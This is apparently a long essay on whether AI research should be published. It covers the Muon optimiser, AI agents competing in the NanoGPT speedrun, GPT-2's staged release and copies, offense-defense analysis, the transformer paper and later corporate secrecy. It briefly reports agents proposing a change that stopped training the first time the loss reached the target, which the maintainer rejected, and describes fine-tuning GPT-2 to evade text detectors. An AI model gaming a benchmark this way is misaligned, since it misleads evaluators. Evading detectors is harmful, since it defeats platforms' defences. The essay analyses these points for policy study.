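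Calculating *U* and *V* exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales the matrix down and applies the same formula five times, which changes each strength *x* to

3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵

A direction with strength 0.1 goes to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71 in five steps. A direction that starts ten times weaker, at 0.01, ends at 0.70. The results vary around 1 without settling there, but Jordan found that this made little difference. The formula only adds and multiplies matrices, which graphics chips do very fast. In the speedrun, Muon needed about a third less training data than the alternative and added less than 2% to the running time.

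Jordan announced Muon in an October 2024 post on X and published a fuller account on a personal website. The central idea owed a lot to informal sharing. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had suggested this kind of formula for a related optimiser, and Bernstein sent Jordan a draft of their paper, which prompted the experiments that led to Muon. Many of the practical details came from earlier speedruns on small images.

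METR names Kimi K2 from Moonshot AI and GLM-4.5 from Z.ai as large language models trained with Muon. Both are Chinese open-weight models released in July 2025, nine months after Jordan's post. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, some 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model, and Moonshot had to modify Muon to keep training stable at that size. A conference with a policy on risky research could not have intervened, because Muon could spread without being submitted to one.

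### AI agents as contestants

The speedrun's history gives AI agents a series of problems with known solutions. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns it into 19 tasks. In each, an agent receives the program behind one record and has to achieve the improvement that led to the next. It may get hints in one of three formats, from pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-plain language) to a description like a short research paper. Agents built on the best reasoning models of the time struggled even with detailed hints.

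Within a year, agents were contributing records too. METR's April review found four records that the official history credits jointly to an AI system and a human. *Aster* (2026) describes one of these systems, which cut the time from 96.8 seconds to 95.2 by making better use of the chips' memory. Another system, Station, found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as fairly shallow, though no more so than many recent human ones. It's unclear how much guidance the systems had or how many attempts failed.

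For its July study, METR ran agents itself and recorded what they spent. Six models each worked alone from the 78th record, with up to $10,000 for computing and model use. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 achieved a real speedup of about 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains from two older models were only random noise. By METR's estimate, Opus 4.8 did better than a human with the same budget up to about $3,300, and worse above that. This threshold depends heavily on the price of human work, falling to $120 if people can produce each 1% speedup for $1,000 and rising to $14,400 if they need $10,000.

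The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best agents' ideas but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The rejected ideas included a change that stopped training the first time the loss reached the target.

The company Prime Intellect tested agents on a different track, where entrants may change only the optimiser and related settings and try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. In its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), 18 models made 153 attempts without internet access. Each attempt started from 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, while most models closed less than a third. The better models differed mainly in how carefully they experimented. They repeated borderline tests, went back to ideas that had failed under earlier conditions and removed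 additions that no longer helped. None of the 18 models produced a fundamentally new method.

Agents were further behind humans in other tests. Prime Intellect cites one by the company Intology, in which agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress in under three days. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. These results are consistent with each other if current agents are good at refining and combining known methods but poor at inventing new ones. In that case, published ideas would be especially valuable to them.

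### When AI systems read the research logs

In May, Prime Intellect gave two agents access to the speedrun's public code and to proposals contributors were still discussing. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents did about 10,000 training runs over two weeks and beat the human record of 2,990 steps, with the better agent reaching 2,930. They relied heavily on methods people had posted only days or weeks before. When Prime Intellect required them to come up with new ideas, they could not improve on the baseline.

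The agents did not reliably check for new proposals. Claude Code found Contra-Muon, an important ingredient, only because Prime Intellect had to restart it, after which it checked the public contributions again.

GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments. In May, with access to other people's work, it got down to 2,950 steps, but in August, offline, it got down to only 3,234. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of open logs, because in May the model also had far more time, some human help and the other agent's results to build on. Still, the difference is large enough that the shared work probably explains a good part of it.

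Detailed logs can also supply much of the know-how that papers leave out, including failed attempts. Speedrun contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. A person is unlikely to read thousands of logs to avoid repeating those failures, but an AI agent can search the logs in minutes.

In an example from *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), two agents had to train a small chatbot, one using a conventional paper and the other using a research package that included a record of earlier attempts. After six minutes, the agent with the package noted from this record that the reference method scored about 0.85 and that no earlier agent had matched it, so it knew early on which method to start from. The example shows how such records help, but each agent made only one attempt, so it doesn't measure the size of the benefit.

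Prime Intellect published its agents' notes, the logs of all 10,000 runs and the code, so the next agents can learn from them too. This saves independent researchers from having to pay for the same experiments. Each published round of automated research can also make the next one cheaper for anyone, including developers who put little effort into safety.

The same openness makes it harder to tell how close AI is to automating AI research, an ability that several companies treat as a danger threshold in their safety policies. OpenAI has used the speedrun to test for this ability, but a model that saw the published records in training can get inflated results. METR found signs of such contamination when it started agents from the 12th record, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said publicly whether it trains models on the speedrun. Cutting off internet access, as Prime Intellect did in August,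 doesn't prevent a model from using what it learned in training.

### What withholding code would prevent

Withholding a framework would do little to stop misuse. If Facebook had not released PyTorch in 2017, researchers and criminals could still have used TensorFlow, which was already free. The mathematics of automatic differentiation is decades older than both frameworks. A framework also contains no dangerous knowledge that its developers could remove, because a cancer detector and a program that writes malware use the same multiplication.

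The marginal risk of PyTorch is therefore close to zero under Kapoor and colleagues' procedure, which starts by naming a specific threat. But that procedure is badly suited to a tool that makes every later project take slightly less work. Pilz and colleagues' formula, *p* = *f*(*h*(*i*)), also misses part of the effect, because it includes chips and algorithms but not the hours engineers save. Someone who worries about the pace of AI may regret this general acceleration without being able to name a harmful use. Safety researchers, however, rely on the same frameworks to look inside models and test them, and would lose the same time if the frameworks didn't exist.

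One direct danger of shared code is that an attacker can reach many users through it. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package under the name of a component that PyTorch needed. For five days, people who installed the test version of PyTorch on Linux in the usual way also installed the malicious package, which could copy files from their machines. Maintainers can reduce this risk by checking where components come from, without restricting who may use the framework.

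The speedrun is a harder case because it produces new techniques. A commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* compared it to hobbyists finding better ways to grow ordinary *E. coli* rather than a dangerous pathogen, and thought it unlikely to produce a substantial advance for large developers. This is true of most records, which save a second or two on a tiny model, but it is wrong about Muon, whose value for much larger models was far from obvious when Jordan posted it. Reviewing every record before publication would delay dozens of harmless changes to catch one that matters, and the reviewers might well have let Muon through.

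## GPT-2: a language model held back over fears of misuse

A finished model should be easier to judge before release than a technique like Muon, because its developers can run it and see what it does. OpenAI tried to make that judgment with GPT-2 in 2019, and withheld the largest version for nine months. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* described the decision as the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret for safety reasons.

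### What OpenAI released, and when

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. It could continue a short prompt for several paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 produced reasonable text in about half its attempts on familiar topics such as Brexit, but sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

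The company published a technical paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text. It withheld the large model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

OpenAI withheld the GPT-2 model but explained the technique behind it in the paper. GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of the earlier GPT, with more than ten times the weights and data. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the result, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

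In May the company adopted staged release, publishing successively larger versions. The last one came out on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). The table also gives readers' average credibility rating for each model's news stories.

| Release in 2019 | Weights | Published alongside | Credibility (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
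| February | 124 million | Paper, code for generating text | Not tested |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | Report on social impacts, model contract for sharing with partners | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector | 6.91 |

Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger models under contract. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), partners could not use the model commercially or pass it on. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit papers for review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could block a paper only on safety grounds.

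### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain first tested GPT-2 articles that a person had picked from a larger batch. In one group, 72% of readers found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*.

Kreps and McCain then automated the whole process, since a spammer would want to skip the human selection. They gave each of the three larger models the first sentence of a *New York Times* report on the seizure of a North Korean ship, and each model produced 300 stories. A program removed advertisements and similar stray text. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The credibility scores in the table combine the three ratings.

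The improvement from 355 million to 774 million weights was statistically significant, but the improvement from 774 million to 1.5 billion was not. The largest model still produced more stories with full marks, 19 compared with 14. One reader noticed that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Many others explained away the errors they noticed because the story seemed plausible overall, and nobody wrote that the author might not be human. The models generated all the stories from one sentence, and this survey included no real article for comparison, so it ranks the models without showing how close they came to real journalism.

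OpenAI treated the small final gain as a reason to release the largest model, but it measured that gain against a model it had released in August. Compared with the May model, the gain was 0.84 points, more than four times as large. Each step in a staged release can look harmless when it is compared only with the one before. This is a version of the problem Bengio and colleagues raise about many small additions to risk.

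### Whether software could detect it

OpenAI's simple detector, which counted words and pairs of words, correctly classified 88% of texts for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest when the models chose freely among possible next words. Guessing would give 50%. A stronger detector, built on the language model RoBERTa, reached about 95% on the largest model. Accuracy was lower on short texts and passed 90% only at around 70 English words.

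Even 95% accuracy is too low for a social network. Suppose a model wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of the machine-written posts and 95% of the human-written ones. It flags 95 machine-written posts and 495 human-written ones, so about five in six flags are wrong. OpenAI estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to work in practice. It recommended combining detection with human judgement and account data, such as how quickly someone posts.

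An attacker can also retrain the model. OpenAI tested this with another detector, which classified each text by the probability that the original GPT-2 assigned to it. The detector was 83% to 85% accurate when GPT-2 wrote the texts by choosing among the 40 most likely next words. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, accuracy fell to 76%. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing, and the resulting models quickly learned each ideology's vocabulary and arguments. An existing detector called Grover missed most of this text in a small test. But it almost never flagged human writing, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred would be reason to suspect an account.

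### Whether anyone misused it

OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues report that some users discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly after the February headlines, but showed little understanding of the technology. The discussion had declined by mid-May. By November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse.

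This is reasonable evidence about amateurs, who tend to talk in public, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that it shows very little about intelligence services or organised criminals. They add that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

### The copies

Leahy (2019), then a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced on 6 June that he had copied the largest version of GPT-2. He planned to publish the copy on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimates that he spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project. Google covered the main expense by giving him a week's free use of a large cluster of its AI chips through a research programme.

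Leahy's copy was much weaker than the original. On a test of Wikipedia text, GPT-2's uncertainty about each word was equivalent to choosing among about 19 equally likely words, compared with 44 for his model. On another test the figures were 9 and 109. In his *Addendum*, Leahy doubts that the copy could generate text as well as even the smallest official model. He had at least as much computing power as OpenAI, but he had to guess training details that the GPT-2 paper left out, and lacking this unwritten know-how made a large difference.

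On 13 June Leahy decided not to publish. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff had not persuaded him, according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Leahy came to think that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that researchers needed to get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before then. He still stood by most of his original arguments about GPT-2 itself. One commenter called the decision purely symbolic because the copy hardly worked, and Leahy agreed that it was symbolic.

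Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their copy in August. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, values the computing, which Google again provided, at about $50,000 and reports results close to GPT-2's on most tests. Unlike Leahy, they started from the published code of Grover, which is a text generator as well as a detector, and kept most of its settings. Grover's code probably supplied much of the know-how that OpenAI's paper lacked, though two projects are too few to prove this. OpenAI's precautions could be no more effective than those of other groups with similar models.

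By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The public therefore had something close to the largest model after about six months rather than nine. OpenWebText, the students' imitation of the withheld dataset, outlasted their model. In April 2023 people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

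### The dispute over the decision

Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists before the announcement, and the digital-rights group EFF objected that reporters had used the full model while the public could not. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator?* considered advance briefings normal but thought an honest headline would have reported an improved text generator. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described academic specialists' reaction as largely negative, with many saying the model was nothing special.

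Others were more concerned that withholding the model would limit scrutiny of it. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and research director at Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS" and said the secrecy put academics at a big disadvantage, according to The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019). Universities could not afford to train such models, and they could not check this one for flaws without access to it. The partnerships only partly addressed this problem, since they covered four institutions and gave OpenAI a say over what those institutions published.

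Some outsiders thought OpenAI should have withheld the full model for longer. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* pointed to the many fake comments sent to the US telecommunications regulator, the FCC, in support of ending net neutrality. People spotted them because nearly all followed the same template. GPT-2 could have written each one differently at almost no cost.

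OpenAI gave reasons for withholding GPT-2 that did not require the model to be very dangerous. Its researchers Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage said they were not highly confident that good uses would outweigh bad ones, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*. The company also wanted to try out publication norms before the stakes rose. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, accepted that a company could use safety as a pretext for protecting its commercial interests. She proposed that developers explain what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can criticise weak excuses.

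The experiment had mixed results as a test of norms. The developers of Grover and the companies Hugging Face and AI21 Labs also held back their larger models, at least for a time, and the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits, began work on publication guidance. But the software company Salesforce published a large language model in full, and by November anyone could download models larger than GPT-2.

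Later experience suggests that OpenAI worried too early. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) describes a 2024 essay in which Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, compared the decision to a trader being right about what will happen but wrong about when. By 2024, much larger models were freely available. GPT-2 did little harm, but that does not show that the delay prevented any, because the misuse OpenAI looked for did not appear after it released the smaller models either.

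### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its approach "responsible disclosure", a term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Gokaslan objected that such delays often last only about a month. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by saying these models were not dangerous. He later argued that their dangers were a reason to publish Salesforce's own, so that researchers could study defences.

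In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether the comparison holds. They considered only deliberate misuse, leaving out the wider benefits of open science, and listed the factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more.

How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another anyway, whether they can understand and apply it, and whether the publication contains everything they need. Some defensive knowledge also helps attackers, such as the design of a detector they want to evade.

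The first considerations also apply to defenders, who may already know about the threat. Beyond that, the benefit depends on how many more people will look for a solution after publication, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Publication makes the most difference to people who can use a result but could not have produced it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this range depends on what a group releases. A new scientific idea mainly helps experts who had almost reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, since experts can rebuild it from the paper, and weights help people who cannot afford to train the model.

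### Software flaws compared with GPT-2

| Factor | Typical software flaw | GPT-2's full weights |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery without publication | Likely, since new flaws keep turning up | Possible for skilled groups within months, unlikely for most spammers |
| Sharing among attackers | Varies | OpenAI found no clear sharing of malicious code |
| Ability to use it | Little skill needed once attack code exists | Moderate programming skill |
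| Completeness | Attack code can be enough by itself | Reliable, convincing messages still needed human oversight |
| Use for both attack and defence | Knowing the flaw shows programmers what to repair | Sample texts help train detectors, and detectors help attackers evade them |
| People working on a defence | The software's maker and outside programmers | Universities, AI companies and online platforms |
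| Available fix | A patch, often within weeks, that removes the flaw | Imperfect detection and checks on account behaviour |
| Spreading the fix | Automatic updates | Possible on one platform, slow if readers must change their habits |

The entries on fixes account for most of the difference. A programmer can often fix a software flaw completely in a few weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, so keeping it secret would mainly leave users exposed. This is a good reason to disclose the flaw, at least once the maker has had time to prepare.

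The case for publishing is weaker where repairs are expensive. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and its lock system. The only complete fix was to replace the lock system in each building. Publishing uranium-enrichment methods in the 1960s would have been worse, because a centrifuge design does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

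People can use AI to exploit habits that others have good reasons to keep. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. Listeners recognise people by their voices, and a software update can't change that. Readers also can't easily learn to distrust fake comments without distrusting real ones. Using even a good detector for fake voices might require monitoring private calls.

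Publication may also help defenders less than attackers, because defenders already have the knowledge. Large online platforms employ their own AI researchers, and Facebook's trained a model similar to GPT-2 to study detection. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, judged by security alone, publishing AI research does more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

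The argument that defenders needed GPT-2's weights is weaker than it first appears. The developers of Grover had argued that the best defence against a text generator is the generator itself, but Solaiman and colleagues found that detectors based on RoBERTa, which does not generate text, beat detectors of the same size based on GPT-2. Training them required samples of GPT-2's writing, and OpenAI had published samples from all four models in May, six months before it released the largest model's weights. The weights mattered more to a spammer who had enough programming skill to use them but not the $50,000 needed to train a similar model.

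On security alone, releasing the weights probably helped attackers slightly more than defenders. The effect was small because the text was unreliable and other models soon performed as well. People were also already using the smaller versions to complete computer code, correct grammar and write fiction. Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis deliberately leaves out these benefits, but with them included, the November release looks reasonable. The case for the delay was strongest before August, when the Brown students published their copy. Even then, the delay affected some groups far more than others, and a mathematical model can make that difference more precise.

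It is harder to decide how much weight a developer should give to what others will publish. OpenAI cited the likelihood of replication as one reason for releasing each larger model, and the Brown students said that their work was not unique. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reasoning because every group could use it to excuse itself. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. That is a sensible way to design a norm, but a poor way to predict what a single delay will achieve. If several groups can each release a model alone, the group least worried about releasing it decides for everyone, a problem Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse. In June, Leahy kept one weak copy private for the sake of a norm, and two months later the Brown students released a better one.

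## The transformer paper and the later turn to secrecy

OpenAI could hold back GPT-2's weights in 2019, but the network's design was already public. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) had introduced the transformer, the architecture of GPT-2 and of nearly every large language model since. The researchers worked at Google, which let them publish it in full. OpenAI reversed its GPT-2 approach with GPT-4 in 2023, selling access to the model and keeping the technique secret.

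### How the transformer works

Before 2017, most neural networks for language were recurrent. A recurrent network processes one word at a time and updates a running summary of the text, so it must finish each word before starting the next. This makes poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. Information about an early word also has to be kept through every later update, which makes links between distant words hard to learn.

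When a transformer processes a word, it can use information directly from any earlier word through a calculation called attention. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query (what would help to interpret the word), a key (what kind of information the word provides for interpreting others) and a value (the information itself). Attention works like a lookup that compares a word's query with the keys and returns a blend of all the values, with the best matches counting most.

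To interpret "it" in the sentence "Anna dropped the glass and it broke", the program compares the query for "it" with the key of each earlier word, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Ignoring "the" and "and", the totals might be 16 for "glass", 8 for "Anna" and 0 for "dropped". The program divides these by 8, the square root of the lists' length (64 in the original design), to get 2, 1 and 0. A function called softmax turns these scores into shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. The program then mixes the three words' values in those proportions, so the new description of "it" comes mostly from the value for "glass".

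For a whole text, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, and *d* as the length of each key, the formula is:

attention = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) × *V*

Each layer runs eight such lookups in parallel. The part of the network that writes text cannot look up later words, because it has to learn to predict them.

During training, a computer can do the lookups for every word in a text at the same time. But a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. Google's later papers on memory describe attempts to reduce that number.

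### Why rivals could build on it

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translation, where it beat the best earlier English-to-French system with about a fiftieth of the computation. The larger version trained in three and a half days on one machine with eight chips, and the smaller one in 12 hours, so a university could afford to repeat the work. The paper gave the size of every layer, the dropout rate and the formula for the step size. The data were public, and Google released its code. Anyone copying the transformer therefore had to guess far less than Connor Leahy did when he copied GPT-2.

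OpenAI's first GPT model appeared a year after the transformer paper and used its architecture. Márquez, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, calls the architecture a fundamental component of OpenAI's models. Google also benefited, because outsiders spent years improving an architecture it used itself, but it had given a future competitor the basis for its models.

A safety review in 2017 would probably not have stopped the transformer paper, because reviewers would have seen only a faster translation system. The risks people now associate with language models come from much larger networks, which nobody had trained yet.

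### OpenAI stops describing its models

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 said that the organisation published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. OpenAI promised to share more research on safety, policy and standards. The charter did not list competition as a reason for secrecy.

In 2020 OpenAI published the size and architecture of GPT-3, but its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training computation, data or training method. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important.

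The same publication did include a long account of safety tests, so OpenAI kept part of the charter's promise. OpenAI also said it would give more technical details to outside parties who could advise on how much to disclose.

### DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, had made publishing harder too. It relied on seven current and former research scientists, according to Ars Technica's republication of the story, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*. DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also needed several approvals to publish, according to the summary of the report in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). One scientist told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the group releasing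 the transformer papers now.

DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that the new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that the rules spared researchers from spending months on work the company would not approve.

Commercial and safety motives can both lead a company to embargo research, but it should withhold different papers depending on the motive. A company worried about rivals would withhold useful training methods and results that make its products look bad. One worried about misuse would withhold dangerous methods, but would have no reason to hide a finding that its own model was unsafe. DeepMind's reported choices fit the commercial motive better. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* notes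 that the withheld work included research in which Google's models performed worse than others. One employee told the Financial Times that DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rival models.

The same employee said that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation. The person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said it publishes them once the affected developer has had a chance to fix the flaws. These are anonymous accounts of a few papers, so they can't show how often DeepMind blocks or publishes such work.

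Commercial motives also explain the length of the embargo more easily than safety does. A six-month delay gives Google's product teams a head start whatever anyone else does, but it improves safety only if somebody uses the time to prepare a defence. The chief executive of the start-up Iris.ai warned that the rules would stifle innovation (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025).

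### How much a few published ideas were worth

The stakes of publishing techniques or keeping them secret depend on how much of AI's progress comes from techniques rather than from larger computers. Researchers usually measure a technique by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computation the old method needs to match the new one's performance.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gains in language models between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. They replaced components of a small modern transformer with older versions and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes raised it by less than a factor of two. They also trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading type of recurrent network before 2017, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times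 less computation to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale.

They then extended these trends to the computing budgets of 2023, which gave a total gain of about 3,360 times:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times | 16% |
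| All other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

The gains multiply, so the shares are based on their logarithms. The two largest entries, 88% of the total, come from published papers. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper described the better balance and corrected a 2020 OpenAI paper, which had led developers to build models too large for the amount of training text. The 2020 paper's lead author, Jared Kaplan, is now chief science officer at Anthropic.

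The figure of 352 is extrapolated a long way, from experiments whose largest transformer had only 29 million weights, so a small error in the measured trend would change it a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data themselves. Their account can include only inventions that somebody has described, and it ends before developers began training models to reason at length. An earlier study of historical models put the total at 22,000 times. Unlisted improvements, better data or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

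If the pattern is right, the transformer paper helped large developers far more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation, that researchers found techniques suited to huge computers because they were building such computers. With less hardware, they might have found other techniques.

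To compare the effects of better data and better model recipes, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's best public recipe with each year's public dataset, from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data was worth a factor of 12 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. Their starting point was GPT-2's architecture trained on OpenWebText, the Brown students' imitation of OpenAI's withheld dataset. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison does not measure the transformer's contribution. They tested small models on fairly easy questions and warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models. They also think many model improvements were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, which their measure does not capture.

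### The estimate of sixfold a year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured the overall pace without tracing its causes. They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. When many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a statistical fit can estimate both how capable each model is and how hard each test is. They then related a model's capability *C* to the computation *F* used to train it:

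*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of more computation when the recipe stays the same, and *b* is the quality of the recipe, including its data. The estimate of *k*, an average of 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained using the same recipe. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

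The plausible range runs from 1 to 50 times. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*, since the first two Llama families imply a rate of 4 or 5 and the third implies 20. The method assumes that a better recipe helps small and large models equally, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. It also requires estimates of training computation, which companies rarely disclose. If outsiders overestimate the computation behind recent leading models, they will underestimate how fast the recipes are improving.

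MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation later developers needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. Some of those existing models, such as Grok 3, had probably used far more computation than their capability required, which would make catching up look easier than it usually is.

If new techniques make computation six times as efficient each year, a developer six months behind on every technique would need about 2.4 times as much computation to keep up. A single paper under DeepMind's embargo would normally account for a small part of that extra computation. The exception is a paper as important as the transformer paper. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such techniques can look unimpressive in small experiments. Neither a company's reviewers nor its competitors can reliably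 identify them in advance.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Jared Kaplan has access to figures that outside researchers have to estimate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published the pre-training loss of Anthropic's models, after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had done the same for OpenAI's. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026), Kaplan states that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

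This is strong evidence that the size of a training run is a poor guide to a model's ability. It does not show how fast progress has been or which techniques were responsible. Kaplan also calls computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). Some algorithmic progress therefore took a lot of computation to find, even if the final training run needed little.

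Loss curves can also miss improvements from reinforcement learning and other later training. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, yet their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability rose from 130 to 140.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A loss curve alone can't show how much of this acceleration came from better techniques and how much from more computation.

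### How secrets get out

Employees who leave a company often take its techniques with them. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures from Zeki, a company that tracks AI talent (Fortune, 2026). DeepMind was adding about two people in these roles for each one who left, down from roughly 12. Zeki's researchers think the tighter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists. If so, rules meant to keep ideas inside the company are driving out people who know them. Pay and the rapid growth of DeepMind's rivals could explain the departures equally well.

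Competitors can also get hints from products, because once they see that something works, they know it is worth trying. For example, OpenAI released its first reasoning model a few months before DeepSeek published its own method for training one.

Disclosing even a single number can help rivals. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that disclosing how little computation Claude needed would hurt the company competitively, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Rivals now know there are better methods to look for. McCandlish thought the public importance of the information outweighed the competitive harm.

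Groups with large computers can rediscover a secret technique most easily. If a technique helps only at large scale, a university team could think of it, test it on a small model and discard it. Secrecy may therefore delay universities and small companies for longer than it delays the rivals a company most wants to stay ahead of.

### Models too risky to release, and evidence nobody outside can see

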